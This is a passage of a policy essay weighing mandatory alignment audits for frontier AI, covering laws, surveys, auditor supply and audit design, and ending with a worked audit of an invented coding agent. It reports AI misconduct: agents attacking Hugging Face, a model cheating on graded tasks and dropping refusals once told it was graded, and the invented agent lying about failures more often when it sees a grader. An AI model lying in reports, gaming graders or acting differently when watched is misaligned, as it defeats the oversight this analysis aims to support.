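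Ball objects on political grounds that restricted access favours those who are already powerful. If only the government and a few large companies can use the best models, the public can't see how those models are used, and new organisations can't discover better uses.

He nevertheless offers many of the arguments in the administration's defence. He considers the security concerns legitimate and agrees with the administration that something had to be done about catastrophic risk. Most of the officials making the decisions had not worked on AI policy a year earlier, when others in and around the administration were dismissing the danger. They faced models with serious hacking abilities and had no orderly procedure to follow. A government can also lift a restriction later but can't undo an attack.

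This is a good argument for a short pause but a poor one for a pause without an end date or stated conditions, because the developer then can't know what to fix. An alignment audit wouldn't obviously have helped Anthropic or OpenAI get approval, since the government was worried about misuse by hackers and nobody had said what evidence would count.

The limits also didn't address the risk from OpenAI's own tests, because they only restricted who could buy GPT-5.6. In July, some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

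### What the companies support

Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Illinois law, according to The Korea Times. OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement for an independent organisation to assess developers' safety measures, though not the bill as a whole. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that this was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had called in September for mandatory national safety requirements.

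The industry has been less keen on review before release. Trump planned to sign a broader version of his June order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed was voluntary.

Trade groups and their critics disagreed mainly about whether federal law should override state law. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade associations supported the draft, while organisations including the trade union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen raised concerns about the override.

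That draft would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill that followed keeps licensed verifiers only for the very largest companies.

The two companies do support audits, which makes legislation easier to pass. But neither the Illinois audit nor the FRONTIER Act's assessment could block a release on its own. A company gives up far less by supporting them than by supporting a rule that could, especially if a single federal rule would replace several state ones. Anthropic's draft bill would allow a judge to suspend a model, but only if a catastrophe were imminent.

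### California's case against OpenAI

Even where no law requires permission to release a model, a government can sue the developer afterwards. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, the same week the company announced its agreements with four outside assessors. According to ITPro, he claims that the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents showed a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's internal culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

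These are allegations, and the case is only weeks old. The attack is well documented, but a court would have to decide whether the other incidents happened as Bonta describes them, whether they amount to a loss of control, and whether any of this broke the law. The claim about OpenAI's culture will probably be the hardest to prove, although OpenAI's record of noticing warning signs and letting the tests continue gives Bonta some evidence for it.

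Enforcement after the fact has advantages. Developers don't have to wait for approval, and a judge considers what a company did rather than a prediction, based on a test, of what its model might do. But the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only if the expected penalty exceeds what it gains from taking the risk.

In the earlier example, launching Heron on time leaves Calder $34 million better off than waiting. If one such launch in four led to a successful case, the penalty would have to exceed $136 million to make waiting the cheaper choice. Even if Heron's fault fell under the Illinois law, Calder would pay at most $1 million for a first violation. The European maximum would exceed $136 million if Calder's yearly turnover were above about $4.5 billion.

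MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that in all three states only the attorney general can enforce the frontier AI law. Victims therefore can't sue over a violation, but they may still have claims under ordinary law, where damages could be much larger than these fines. They would have difficulty showing what the developer knew. An audit report from before the release could show this, but developers can avoid creating one under the laws now in force.

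## What experts and the public say, and how many auditors there are

No law yet requires an alignment audit before release, but experts and voters have supported some kind of testing for years. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports a survey in which 51 of the 92 experts invited gave their views on 50 safety practices. Of those who responded, 98%, or all but one person, somewhat or strongly agreed that companies trying to build AI as capable as people should assess a model's risks before deploying it. The same share agreed that these companies should commission third-party model audits.

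The survey supports a legal requirement less strongly than it appears to. The experts said what companies should do, but not what the law should require or what should happen after a bad result. They came from AI companies, academia and civil society, so the survey hardly covered the businesses that buy models and would have to wait for them. The 41 people who didn't reply may also have cared less about safety practices than those who did.

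*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on whether particular measures would reduce risk. Third-party audits before deployment were among the three measures, out of 27, that stood out, with more than 60% agreement in each of four areas of risk. But several experts worried that audits could be flawed or biased, that many risks have no standard evaluation method, and that tests before deployment may not predict what happens afterwards. Some doubted that governments have enough expertise to be the auditors. One expert commented that audits may be most useful for specific, well-defined risks, such as help with biological weapons. That would make alignment audits less useful, because auditors can't define a hidden aim precisely before they find it.

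Both surveys took place before March 2025, when Anthropic published the first auditing game to be called an alignment audit, so the experts were judging audits in general. A new survey would be useful, but company employees may now be less willing to answer frankly. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees, two of whom believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were "afraid to speak", which OpenAI disputes.

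### What voters support

The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) surveyed 1,601 adults in California and found that a majority supported requiring AI companies to test their most advanced systems for safety. By spring 2026, roughly three in four Californians wanted the government to require such testing, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

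The most detailed national figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. It ended the day before the US government cut off access to Fable 5 and a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so neither event influenced the answers.

| Proposal | For | Against or preferred the alternative | Not sure |
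|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts test models for national security risks before release | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| A formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Required government review, instead of voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| A formal review before wide release, instead of relying mostly on companies' own tests | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% |
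| No AI smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate that they can control it | 82% | 8% | 10% |

The third question comes closest to a release requirement. Voters chose between letting companies decide whether the government tests their models and requiring a government review before any public release. Majorities of Democrats (70%), Republicans (62%) and independents (62%) chose the required review. But the question didn't specify what would happen to a model that failed, so the results don't show whether voters wanted the government to have the power to block a release.

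Support also depends on who does the testing. The same voters gave 59% support to testing by government experts and 71% to a bill that required companies to run the tests. Some of the gap is probably due to wording, since the second question also mentioned stopping "bad actors". Republicans supported testing by government experts more than Democrats did (65% against 56%), perhaps because a Republican administration would have been in charge.

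The alternative offered affects support even more. In other questions, 63% preferred a temporary ban on building more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21% preferred the ban to requiring safety measures. Required review might likewise lose some support to a milder rule that the institute didn't offer as a choice, such as a duty to publish test results.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), another national survey from June, has separate questions on two policies. One would require independent outsiders to review the most powerful systems before deployment. The other would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. Separate questions are better because someone can want the review without trusting officials with the power to block a system.

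The AI Policy Institute's questions mostly concern cyberattacks, weapons and other dangerous uses, so they measure support for capability evaluations. The item on controlling AI smarter than humans is closer to alignment, but its 82% is probably inflated, because respondents only had to agree or disagree with a statement and saw no argument against it. Several other questions mentioned red tape or slower innovation, but none gave a price or a length of delay, or explained how often a test might miss a dangerous model or fail a safe one. Voters might feel differently about requiring a test before release if they knew that three out of four failures could be false alarms, as in the invented example of 1,000 models.

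*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the poll, emphasises that majorities in both parties prefer mandatory safety standards to deregulation. The figures support that, but they don't show a preference for any particular kind of audit.

### What evaluators and governments have asked for

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, calls on all frontier AI companies to embed independent evaluators, who would assess models, serious incidents, and the companies' training, deployment and safeguards. The letter had more than 100 signatories at first and later more than 200, including a former OpenAI whistleblower.

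The letter's signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control. They don't want AI companies to own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. They want each company to embed several evaluation organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differ. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the signatories also want evaluators to have the same access as the companies' own safety staff. Anthropic's lowest tier of access doesn't give evaluators full editorial control, because they need the company's approval to publish.

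The letter's signatories mainly ask companies for continuing access, rather than call for a legal condition of release. Many of them also work as evaluators and could gain from extra demand for evaluations. That doesn't make their conditions wrong, but it is a reason not to treat the number of signatures as independent evidence that evaluations work.

Governments have used stronger language with less detail. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office published on 21 September, asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". It also asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and asks UN members to explore a new international institution. The first 22 signatories were the president of the European Commission and 21 leaders from 20 countries,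 including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Nearly 30 countries had backed the statement by October.

The word "mandatory" is puzzling in a request to companies, because the statement doesn't specify who would impose the obligation. It also doesn't mention searching for hidden aims. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement isn't binding, sets no technical thresholds and creates no testing regime. The United States, where most of the developers discussed here are based, wasn't among the first signatories, and neither were China, Britain and France. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

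France did sign the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Prime Minister of Canada published on 9 November. Six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Google, Meta and xAI didn't sign. The declaration names model misalignment as a risk, which makes it more relevant to alignment audits than the September statement. It also supports independent third-party evaluation overseen by national authorities, but throughout a model's life rather than as a test the model must pass before release.

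In an open letter in October, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI models with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of security incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). The scientists want frontier models kept off outside networks at first. Keeping them isolated would have done more than a release audit to prevent the Hugging Face attack.

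Opinion should count in deciding whether to require audits. Voters are entitled to accept slower releases in return for less risk, and experts have no special authority over that trade-off. Broad support in both parties would also make a requirement more legitimate and harder to repeal. But agreement among experts can't make an audit better at catching problems, and voters have even less basis than experts for judging how well it catches them. Huo (2026) notes in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that many questions remain about the state of the science.

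Some specialists also doubt that requiring audits by law would make them good. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests that are only for show. Neither claim has been tested on AI companies, though the Gujarat experiment suggests that the details of the requirement matter greatly.

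### Whether there are enough auditors

Even a popular requirement needs people to carry it out. The number of full-time auditors is

$$N = \frac{R\,s\,t}{12}$$

where *R* is the number of releases a year, *s* is the size of an audit team and *t* is the length of an audit in months.

Anthropic published system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Mythos Preview in April, and at least seven more models between late May and early November. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra bring the total for the two companies to at least 11. If Google, Meta and xAI each released a major model every 110 days, the rate Gomez and colleagues estimated from 2024 data, they would add about ten a year. Since 11 is a minimum, 25 is a reasonable round estimate of releases by the five companies in 2026, although an audit rule might exempt some of the smaller models.

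Apollo's assignment at OpenAI, with six people for four months, gives an idea of the staff and time a deep investigation needs. The table compares it with a one-month audit by a team of the same size. The costs are based on estimates for broad frontier audits, which are $300,000 to $600,000 for a lighter audit and at least $1 million for a deeper one.

| For 25 releases a year | One-month audits | Four-month audits |
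|---|---|---|
| Full-time auditors | About 13 | 50 |
| Average number of audits under way | 2 | 8 |
| Total cost | $7.5–15 million | At least $25 million |

It is unclear whether one month is too short. Six people working full time for a month put in about 960 hours, 20 times as many as the blue team had for each model in the British sandbagging game. But that team had to answer only one question about each model and still got most of its verdicts wrong.

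METR has six employees inside Anthropic, and Apollo has six inside OpenAI. Working only on release audits, these two teams could complete 24 one-month audits a year, nearly enough for every release, but only six four-month audits. These 12 people are a minimum estimate of the supply, because METR and Apollo have other staff, and Transluce, Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute also evaluate models. Still, CNBC describes the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI rely on as a handful of small groups, so 50 experienced people free to spend all year on release audits would be hard to find.

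Some months would also require more auditors than the average. Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Astra all came out in September, so four-month audits of the three would have overlapped and needed 18 people. Companies might make staffing harder by restricting where evaluators can work. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Embedding several organisations at each company, as the evaluators requested in their letter, would require even more people.

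Governments could employ some of the auditors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation's entire $15 million budget would pay for 25 lighter audits at the highest price, or 15 deeper ones, and the centre has other work to do. Sexton wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year. The America First Policy Institute proposed the same figure, which also appeared in an early draft of the federal bill. That would easily cover deeper audits, but it wouldn't immediately provide more experienced auditors.

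Accounting firms have more staff, but The Korea Times article on the Illinois law argues that they would struggle to combine expertise in frontier models with their usual auditing methods. The specialised evaluators have that expertise, but many have research relationships with the developers, which could disqualify them under the law's independence rules. An article in Fortune (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that the FRONTIER Act would turn independent verification into a field of its own that attracts engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. This seems plausible over several years, particularly if the law settles who pays, but it wouldn't help with models released in the first year.

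AI agents could let a small team do more, as they did after the Hugging Face attack. But as Mother Jones notes, the investigators acknowledged in their report that agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". If the agents' work needs careful checking, the shortage of experienced auditors remains. A requirement that took effect soon would probably have to allow short audits for most models or reserve deep ones for a few.

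## How an audit standard could be set and enforced

Someone has to define what an alignment audit must include, even if a shortage of auditors means requiring only short ones. If a law required Calder only to "conduct an alignment audit" of Heron, its fictional coding agent, Calder could comply by running ten easy coding jobs and writing a page of results. A usable standard has to specify which claims the auditor tests, what access the auditor gets, how long the audit lasts and what proof of skill the auditor must provide. It also has to specify the form of the report and what follows from each kind of result.

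### What the standard has to fix

An auditor can test the claim that Heron reports a failed job as a success in fewer than 1% of long coding jobs, because some results would show it to be false. Nobody can test the broader claim that Heron is aligned. OpenAI says the most useful evaluation reports specify which claim the test was designed to support.

Each claim also depends on assumptions about the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulation should make developers state and justify these assumptions. Their examples include the assumptions that somebody has thought of all the important threats, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for real ones, and that the test drew out everything the model can do. They think many such assumptions can't be justified well at present. An alignment audit also has to assume that the model behaves in tests as it would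 in real work.

An auditor's **access** has to match the claim being audited. To check a claim about how the developer trained the model, an auditor needs training records as well as the access required to study the model's behaviour. In its pilot with Apollo, OpenAI will provide records of reinforcement learning with the rewards and available reasoning, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable. A standard could allow withholding on the same grounds and require the company to list whatever it withheld.

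The standard has to cover auditors' security too, because thieves could target an auditor that has deep access to a company's models. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies can reduce this risk by having auditors work on the companies' own systems.

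A minimum **time** is harder to set. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, while Apollo has four months and six people for four claims. Whatever the minimum, it should be counted from when the auditor has the required access. Otherwise, a company could use up the time by handing over its records late.

An auditor can demonstrate skill on control models, some with planted faults and some without. Suppose the examiner uses ten faulty models and requires the auditor to catch at least four. An auditor who catches 60% of such faults passes about 95% of the time, and one who catches 10% passes about 1% of the time. The examiner includes models without planted faults so that an auditor who reports a fault in every model fails.

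Such an exam can identify bad auditors more reliably than good ones. A post from Redwood Research argues that current auditing games don't strongly support the claim that an assessment would catch a misaligned model. Better control models would help, and the Astral Codex Ten post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes one that Anthropic made by training a version of Claude on the worst training environments its researchers could find. The model cheated readily on graded tasks but otherwise behaved like ordinary Claude, for instance by refusing to help with a terrorist plot. It dropped those refusals when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. An auditor who never mentioned grading would probably have missed the worst of the fault. The fault also came from reinforcement learning rather than from fake documents, so it is probably closer to what real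 training produces.

Audit reports need a common structure so that readers can compare audits. Brundage and colleagues want every report to cover the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommendations. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full text, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), notes that disclosure norms differ between developers, outside evaluators, agencies and independent researchers, and proposes principles for all of them.

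The report should also specify when it expires. UK AISI lists changes after release that call for new tests, including fine-tuning for a particular field, new tools such as web search, and a longer context window, which lets the model take in more text at once. The list also includes discoveries by other people, such as a new way around safeguards, so an audit of Heron could go out of date even if Calder changed nothing.

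The remaining choice is which audit results lead to which actions. An absolute limit, such as 1% false reports, is simple to write but may be hard to measure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that reason a lot about being tested respect warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. The tests were therefore more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how often each one misbehaves, which favours a rule that compares a new model with its predecessor.

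A rule that compares a new model with its predecessor is easy to satisfy if the predecessor was bad. Comparing models from several companies helps only partly. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) ask a model and a reference set of other providers' models the same questions, and test whether the model's answers differ from the others' by more than chance. This method needs only black-box access and no agreed standard of correctness. But they designed it to find policies that a provider added on purpose, and it can't find a fault that all the models share.

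### Apollo's design: start from the developer's claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a company try to verify or falsify its safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo calls the principles a minimal starting point and warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

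A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applied the approach to the question of whether models ever try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and control mechanisms. Apollo used this question to derive the four claims it is now assessing at OpenAI, which concern training incentives, test results, internal use and detectable reasoning. It says developers must be able to make all four confidently to continue developing frontier AI safely. The standard would therefore apply throughout development, not only at release.

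Under this design, the developer must state its claims before the audit begins. If Calder claims that training never rewarded subversion, one batch of training records can disprove it. The auditor doesn't have to prove that the model is aligned, and readers can see exactly which claims lack evidence. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo also insisted on what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

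However, the auditor may miss problems that the claims don't cover. Heron could delete failing tests because graders reward clean reports, without trying to subvert anyone's control. All four claims could then be true of a model that regularly misleads its users. A standard based on claims needs a minimum list of claims that the developer can't shorten, and Apollo's four cover only part of what an alignment audit looks for.

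### METR's design: start from what went wrong

METR's October 2026 proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, has three parts. The alignment part covers the developer's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. The control part assesses whether the developer's agents could cause serious harm without being caught. The last part estimates how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research.

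Auditors learn more from an incident than from a rate of misbehaviour, because they can trace an incident to its cause. The Decoder describes METR's earlier proposal, from July, for investigating incidents. Investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident. They would also ask whether copies of the model had colluded, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the behaviour came from particular parts of its training.

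A company may report few incidents only because its monitors miss them or because training has taught the model to hide its misbehavior. The control part of METR's proposal addresses the first possibility by testing the monitors, and the question about training addresses the second.

METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for addressing misalignment than assessments of one model at release. But these assessments fit awkwardly with a requirement to audit each model before release, because a March finding about a company's monitoring doesn't determine whether it may release a particular model in June.

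The two designs work well together because Apollo's provides a fixed set of questions that a regulator can require audits to answer, and METR's gives the auditor a reason to investigate faults that no claim covers.

### Levels of assurance

Neither design says how far a reader should trust the result. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose.

At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, as the baseline for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to soon reach AAL-2, which involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. Auditors would take less for granted at AAL-3 and less still at AAL-4, where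 they could rule out any material deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet, so Brundage and colleagues recommend research and early pilots.

A release requirement based on today's audits would therefore depend partly on the honesty of the company it is meant to restrain. The levels describe how much the auditor had to take on trust, not how accurate the tests were. An auditor with complete access and an honest company could still use a test that catches only one hidden aim in ten, so a certificate needs to state both the level and the accuracy of the tests.

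The paper's listed contributors include people from METR, Apollo, Transluce and Fathom, which could gain work or influence from such a system. According to the paper, being listed doesn't imply endorsing every claim. The paper focuses on models whose weights stay private, according to a summary of Brundage and colleagues on the site Altiorem. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can keep using the model after its certificate expires.

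### Who could set and enforce it

Four kinds of body could do this work, and they could share it.

| Who sets and enforces the standard | Main advantage | Main weakness | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, through a joint body | Knows the technology and can revise rules quickly | Can't bind companies that stay out | Expulsion |
| Private auditors licensed by government | Can grow faster than an agency | Compete for business from the companies they judge | Loss of the certificate and what comes with it |
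| A public agency that tests models itself | Has no clients to lose | Few staff, and open to political pressure | Whatever the law allows, including blocking a release |
| Courts and insurers | Need no new agency | Respond only to losses that the developer has to pay for | Damages, higher premiums or refusal of cover |

A **joint body** could start soonest, because the leading developers already deal with the same few evaluators. But its members would share an interest in lenient terms. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are unsettled, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly to work as an embedded evaluator, although the two companies already run a joint business group. The evaluators' September open letter opposed this kind of tie.

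Insurers could enforce a standard before release by charging less for audited models. In the earlier invented example, passing an audit that catches 60% of misaligned models lowers the chance that a model is misaligned from 5% to 2.3%. If every misaligned model caused the $30 million loss expected from Heron's fault and Calder had to pay $6 million of it, a pass would reduce the insurer's expected payout by about $163,000, which is less than the lowest cost estimate for an outside audit. If courts made Calder pay the full $30 million, the reduction would rise to about $814,000, enough to pay for a lighter audit but not a deeper one. Passing an audit that catches only 10% of misaligned models would earn no discount.

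So insurers can reinforce liability law but can't replace it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests about exclusions for AI risks, and to require explicit insurance cover when buying from frontier developers.

A **public agency** avoids the conflict of interest, and the British institute shows that a government can hire people who do this work well. It would still need a larger budget than America's current agency has, and legal limits on what officials may block.

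### The dispute over private verifiers

Most of the debate is about licensed private auditors. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described one version in 2023, often called a regulatory market, and the nonprofit Fathom promotes a similar one. In the common design, as Scholl summarises it, the government sets standards for outcomes and licenses independent verification organisations. Developers that choose to opt in get partial protection from liability but must obtain certification from one of these organisations. A verifier can lose its licence if its clients don't meet the government's standards. In Hadfield and Clark's version, the private regulator can also impose meaningful penalties on a developer without cutting off its own income. Scholl says Fathom's version leaves this out.

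Supporters expect competition to improve the science, because verifiers would try to measure safety better and more cheaply than their rivals. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, also argues that private verifiers could "insulate the facts" from political decisions. Scholl doubts this, pointing out that the evidence that vaccines are safe hasn't kept them out of politics.

His main objection is that verifiers would compete on speed and price while enforcing only the legal minimum. Developers want little oversight, and he thinks some buyers would too, because they don't bear all the risk. A home buyer wants a strict fire code because they could be hurt in a fire, but a company that buys Heron might prefer an agent with more features and a lenient certificate. Before 2008, credit rating agencies had government approval and similar incentives, and they gave top ratings to bad securities.

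The threat of losing a licence is weaker than it looks, even if the government intends to carry it out. Suppose a verifier passes ten models a year and one misaligned model in ten causes visible harm. If its audits catch 60% of misaligned models, a model it passed will cause visible harm about once every 44 years, compared with about once every 20 years if its audits are worthless. A regulator couldn't tell the two verifiers apart by outcomes soon enough for the threat to be effective.

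A defender of private verifiers could answer that the regulator should judge them by control models and repeated audits instead. The regulator could also assign verifiers at random, so that a developer can't choose a lenient one. Scholl argues that random assignment destroys the competition that was supposed to produce better methods, but that is true only if verifiers compete for clients. In Gujarat, auditors received random assignments and still earned more when their readings were accurate. A regulator could likewise give more audits and higher fees to the verifiers that find the most planted faults without reporting faults in sound models.

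This answers much of Scholl's objection, but the regulator would then assign the work, set the fees and examine the results, so it would need many of the skills that licensing was meant to make unnecessary. Brundage and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke a firm's accreditation. They also want standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms.

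A reader of Scholl's article raised a problem that no incentive scheme can solve. Even an honest auditor can interpret only a small part of what happens inside a model, whereas a rating agency could at least read every loan in a bundle.

### A worked audit

Suppose Calder claims that its training of a new Heron did not reward deception. All the figures that follow are invented.

Taken literally, the claim is almost certainly false, because any grader that makes mistakes will sometimes accept a lie. The auditor therefore asks Calder to say instead that when Heron failed at a task, it got no more reward for claiming success than for admitting failure. This version is narrow enough for evidence to contradict it.

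The auditor requests the items that Apollo Research lists for assessing a training run: intermediate checkpoints, transcripts of the model's attempts, the training environments, the reward signals, the example answers used in earlier training, and records of how staff responded to warning signs. Calder supplies everything, but it kept only 10,000 transcripts from the run.

An AI agent sorts the transcripts, and people check every one it marks as a false report. The grader accepted or rejected each attempt.

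| What Heron did | Attempts | Accepted by the grader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded and said so | 6,000 | 5,700 | 95% |
| Failed and said so | 3,900 | 390 | 10% |
| Failed and claimed success | 100 | 14 | 14% |

Calder points out that the grader accepted 62% of honest reports and only 14% of false ones, so honesty paid. This comparison is misleading because most of the honest reports describe successes. The claim concerns failed attempts, where the difference is

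$$\Delta = 0.14 - 0.10 = 0.04$$

Lying about a failure seems to have raised Heron's chance of a reward by four percentage points. But with only 100 false reports, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +11 points, so lying could have reduced the chance of a reward or as much as doubled it.

Next the auditor gives the finished model 1,000 impossible coding jobs under each of three sets of instructions. Heron falsely claims success in 30 jobs when nothing mentions a grader and in 60 when it can see one. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes telling the model that researchers are watching closely. The third set of instructions adapts this idea, and Heron makes 10 false claims under it.

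These differences are too large to be chance. Heron lies more when it expects a grade and less when it expects a person to check, so it probably can tell that Calder wouldn't approve. But the differences don't show that reinforcement learning taught it to lie. A checkpoint from before that training makes 45 false claims when it can see a grader, and the rise to 60 could be chance. Heron may have learned most of this behavior earlier, perhaps from text about how AI models behave when somebody grades them.

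The auditor concludes that the evidence neither establishes nor refutes the claim. Ten times as many transcripts would probably have settled it. If the two acceptance rates stayed the same, the interval would shrink to between about 2 and 6 points, and the claim would be false. To produce more transcripts, Calder would have to repeat part of the training, which would take three weeks.

Under a **voluntary standard**, Calder launches on time. It can say it complied because the standard required an audit and a published report but no particular result. If its contract let it withdraw before publication, customers might never hear of the audit, so a good standard would have auditors announce each audit at the start. The bank that wants to buy Heron can read the report and decide to rerun every test that Heron reports as passed.

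Under an **audit duty without a gate**, Calder can also launch, but it can't cancel the audit report. The regulator requires a written response within two weeks and orders Calder to keep ten times as many transcripts from its next run. If Heron's false reports later cause a customer a loss, the customer's lawyers can show that Calder had been warned about this behavior, but not that Calder's training caused it.

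Under a release gate, Calder can launch if only a refuted claim blocks release, but it has to wait if it must first establish the claim. It could then either repeat part of the training and save the transcripts, or add a separate program that reruns Heron's tests and argue that the product no longer depends on Heron's honesty. The second option is quicker and may protect customers better, but it covers only lies about tests. Barnett and Thiergart would go further and halt development, not just release, when a developer can't justify the assumptions behind its evaluations.

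### Adding a pass mark later

The release requirement in this example would either allow the release of a model with a known tendency to lie or block one for missing paperwork. A law introduced in stages could avoid that choice for now. Developers would immediately have to give auditors access, undergo audits and publish the results. They would have to meet a pass mark only after audit methods reached an accuracy specified in the law.

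That accuracy has to cover false alarms as well as missed faults. Suppose the law requires auditors to show, at 95% confidence, that they catch more than half of planted faults and wrongly flag fewer than 10% of sound models. An auditor could meet this standard by catching 20 of 30 faulty models and flagging none of 29 sound ones. A team of six would take about three months to examine these 59 models at the pace of the British sandbagging game, though that pace may be too fast.

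A 10% false-alarm rate may be too high for an audit that decides whether a model can be released. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, only 24% of the models that failed the audit were misaligned. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% raises that share to 76%. But to demonstrate the lower rate, an auditor would have to examine 299 aligned models without flagging any, which is realistic only if AI agents do most of the work. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the tools evaluators use to inspect agents are fallible and need to be evaluated too. Running several agents through one hacking benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing credits, so accuracy trials on hundreds of models could be expensive.

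People who want a pass mark now can object that the second stage may never arrive. Developers would face a pass mark only if research improved the audit methods, and they control much of the access and funding that researchers need. Models may also learn to conceal faults faster than auditors learn to find them. The staged law would then be most permissive when the danger was greatest. Barnett and Thiergart would instead treat the auditors' ignorance as a reason to stop. A deadline would reduce this problem. If the methods hadn't reached the required accuracy by a set date, the legislature would have to vote on whether to continue without a pass mark, impose stricter limits on what models may do, or require safety cases instead.

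Opponents of a gate can object that the first stage is more burdensome than it sounds. Companies would have to expose secrets to outsiders, and the few available auditors would spend their time on mandatory reports instead of better methods. Insurers and government buyers might refuse any model with an inconclusive report, which would create a gate before anybody had shown that the audits work. The law could limit this by making every report state how the auditor performed on control models, so that buyers know how much to trust an accusation.

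Both sides can object that auditors would learn to find the kinds of faults that examiners plant, so a high score on the accuracy test might be little evidence that they can find natural ones. The examiners would have to keep the control models secret, replace them often and include faults that nobody designed, such as habits that developers had already found in their own models. The first stage would also help to show how well audits catch natural faults, since developers would have to publish their audits but could release the models whatever the result. A gate would remove part of this evidence because models that failed would not reach customers.
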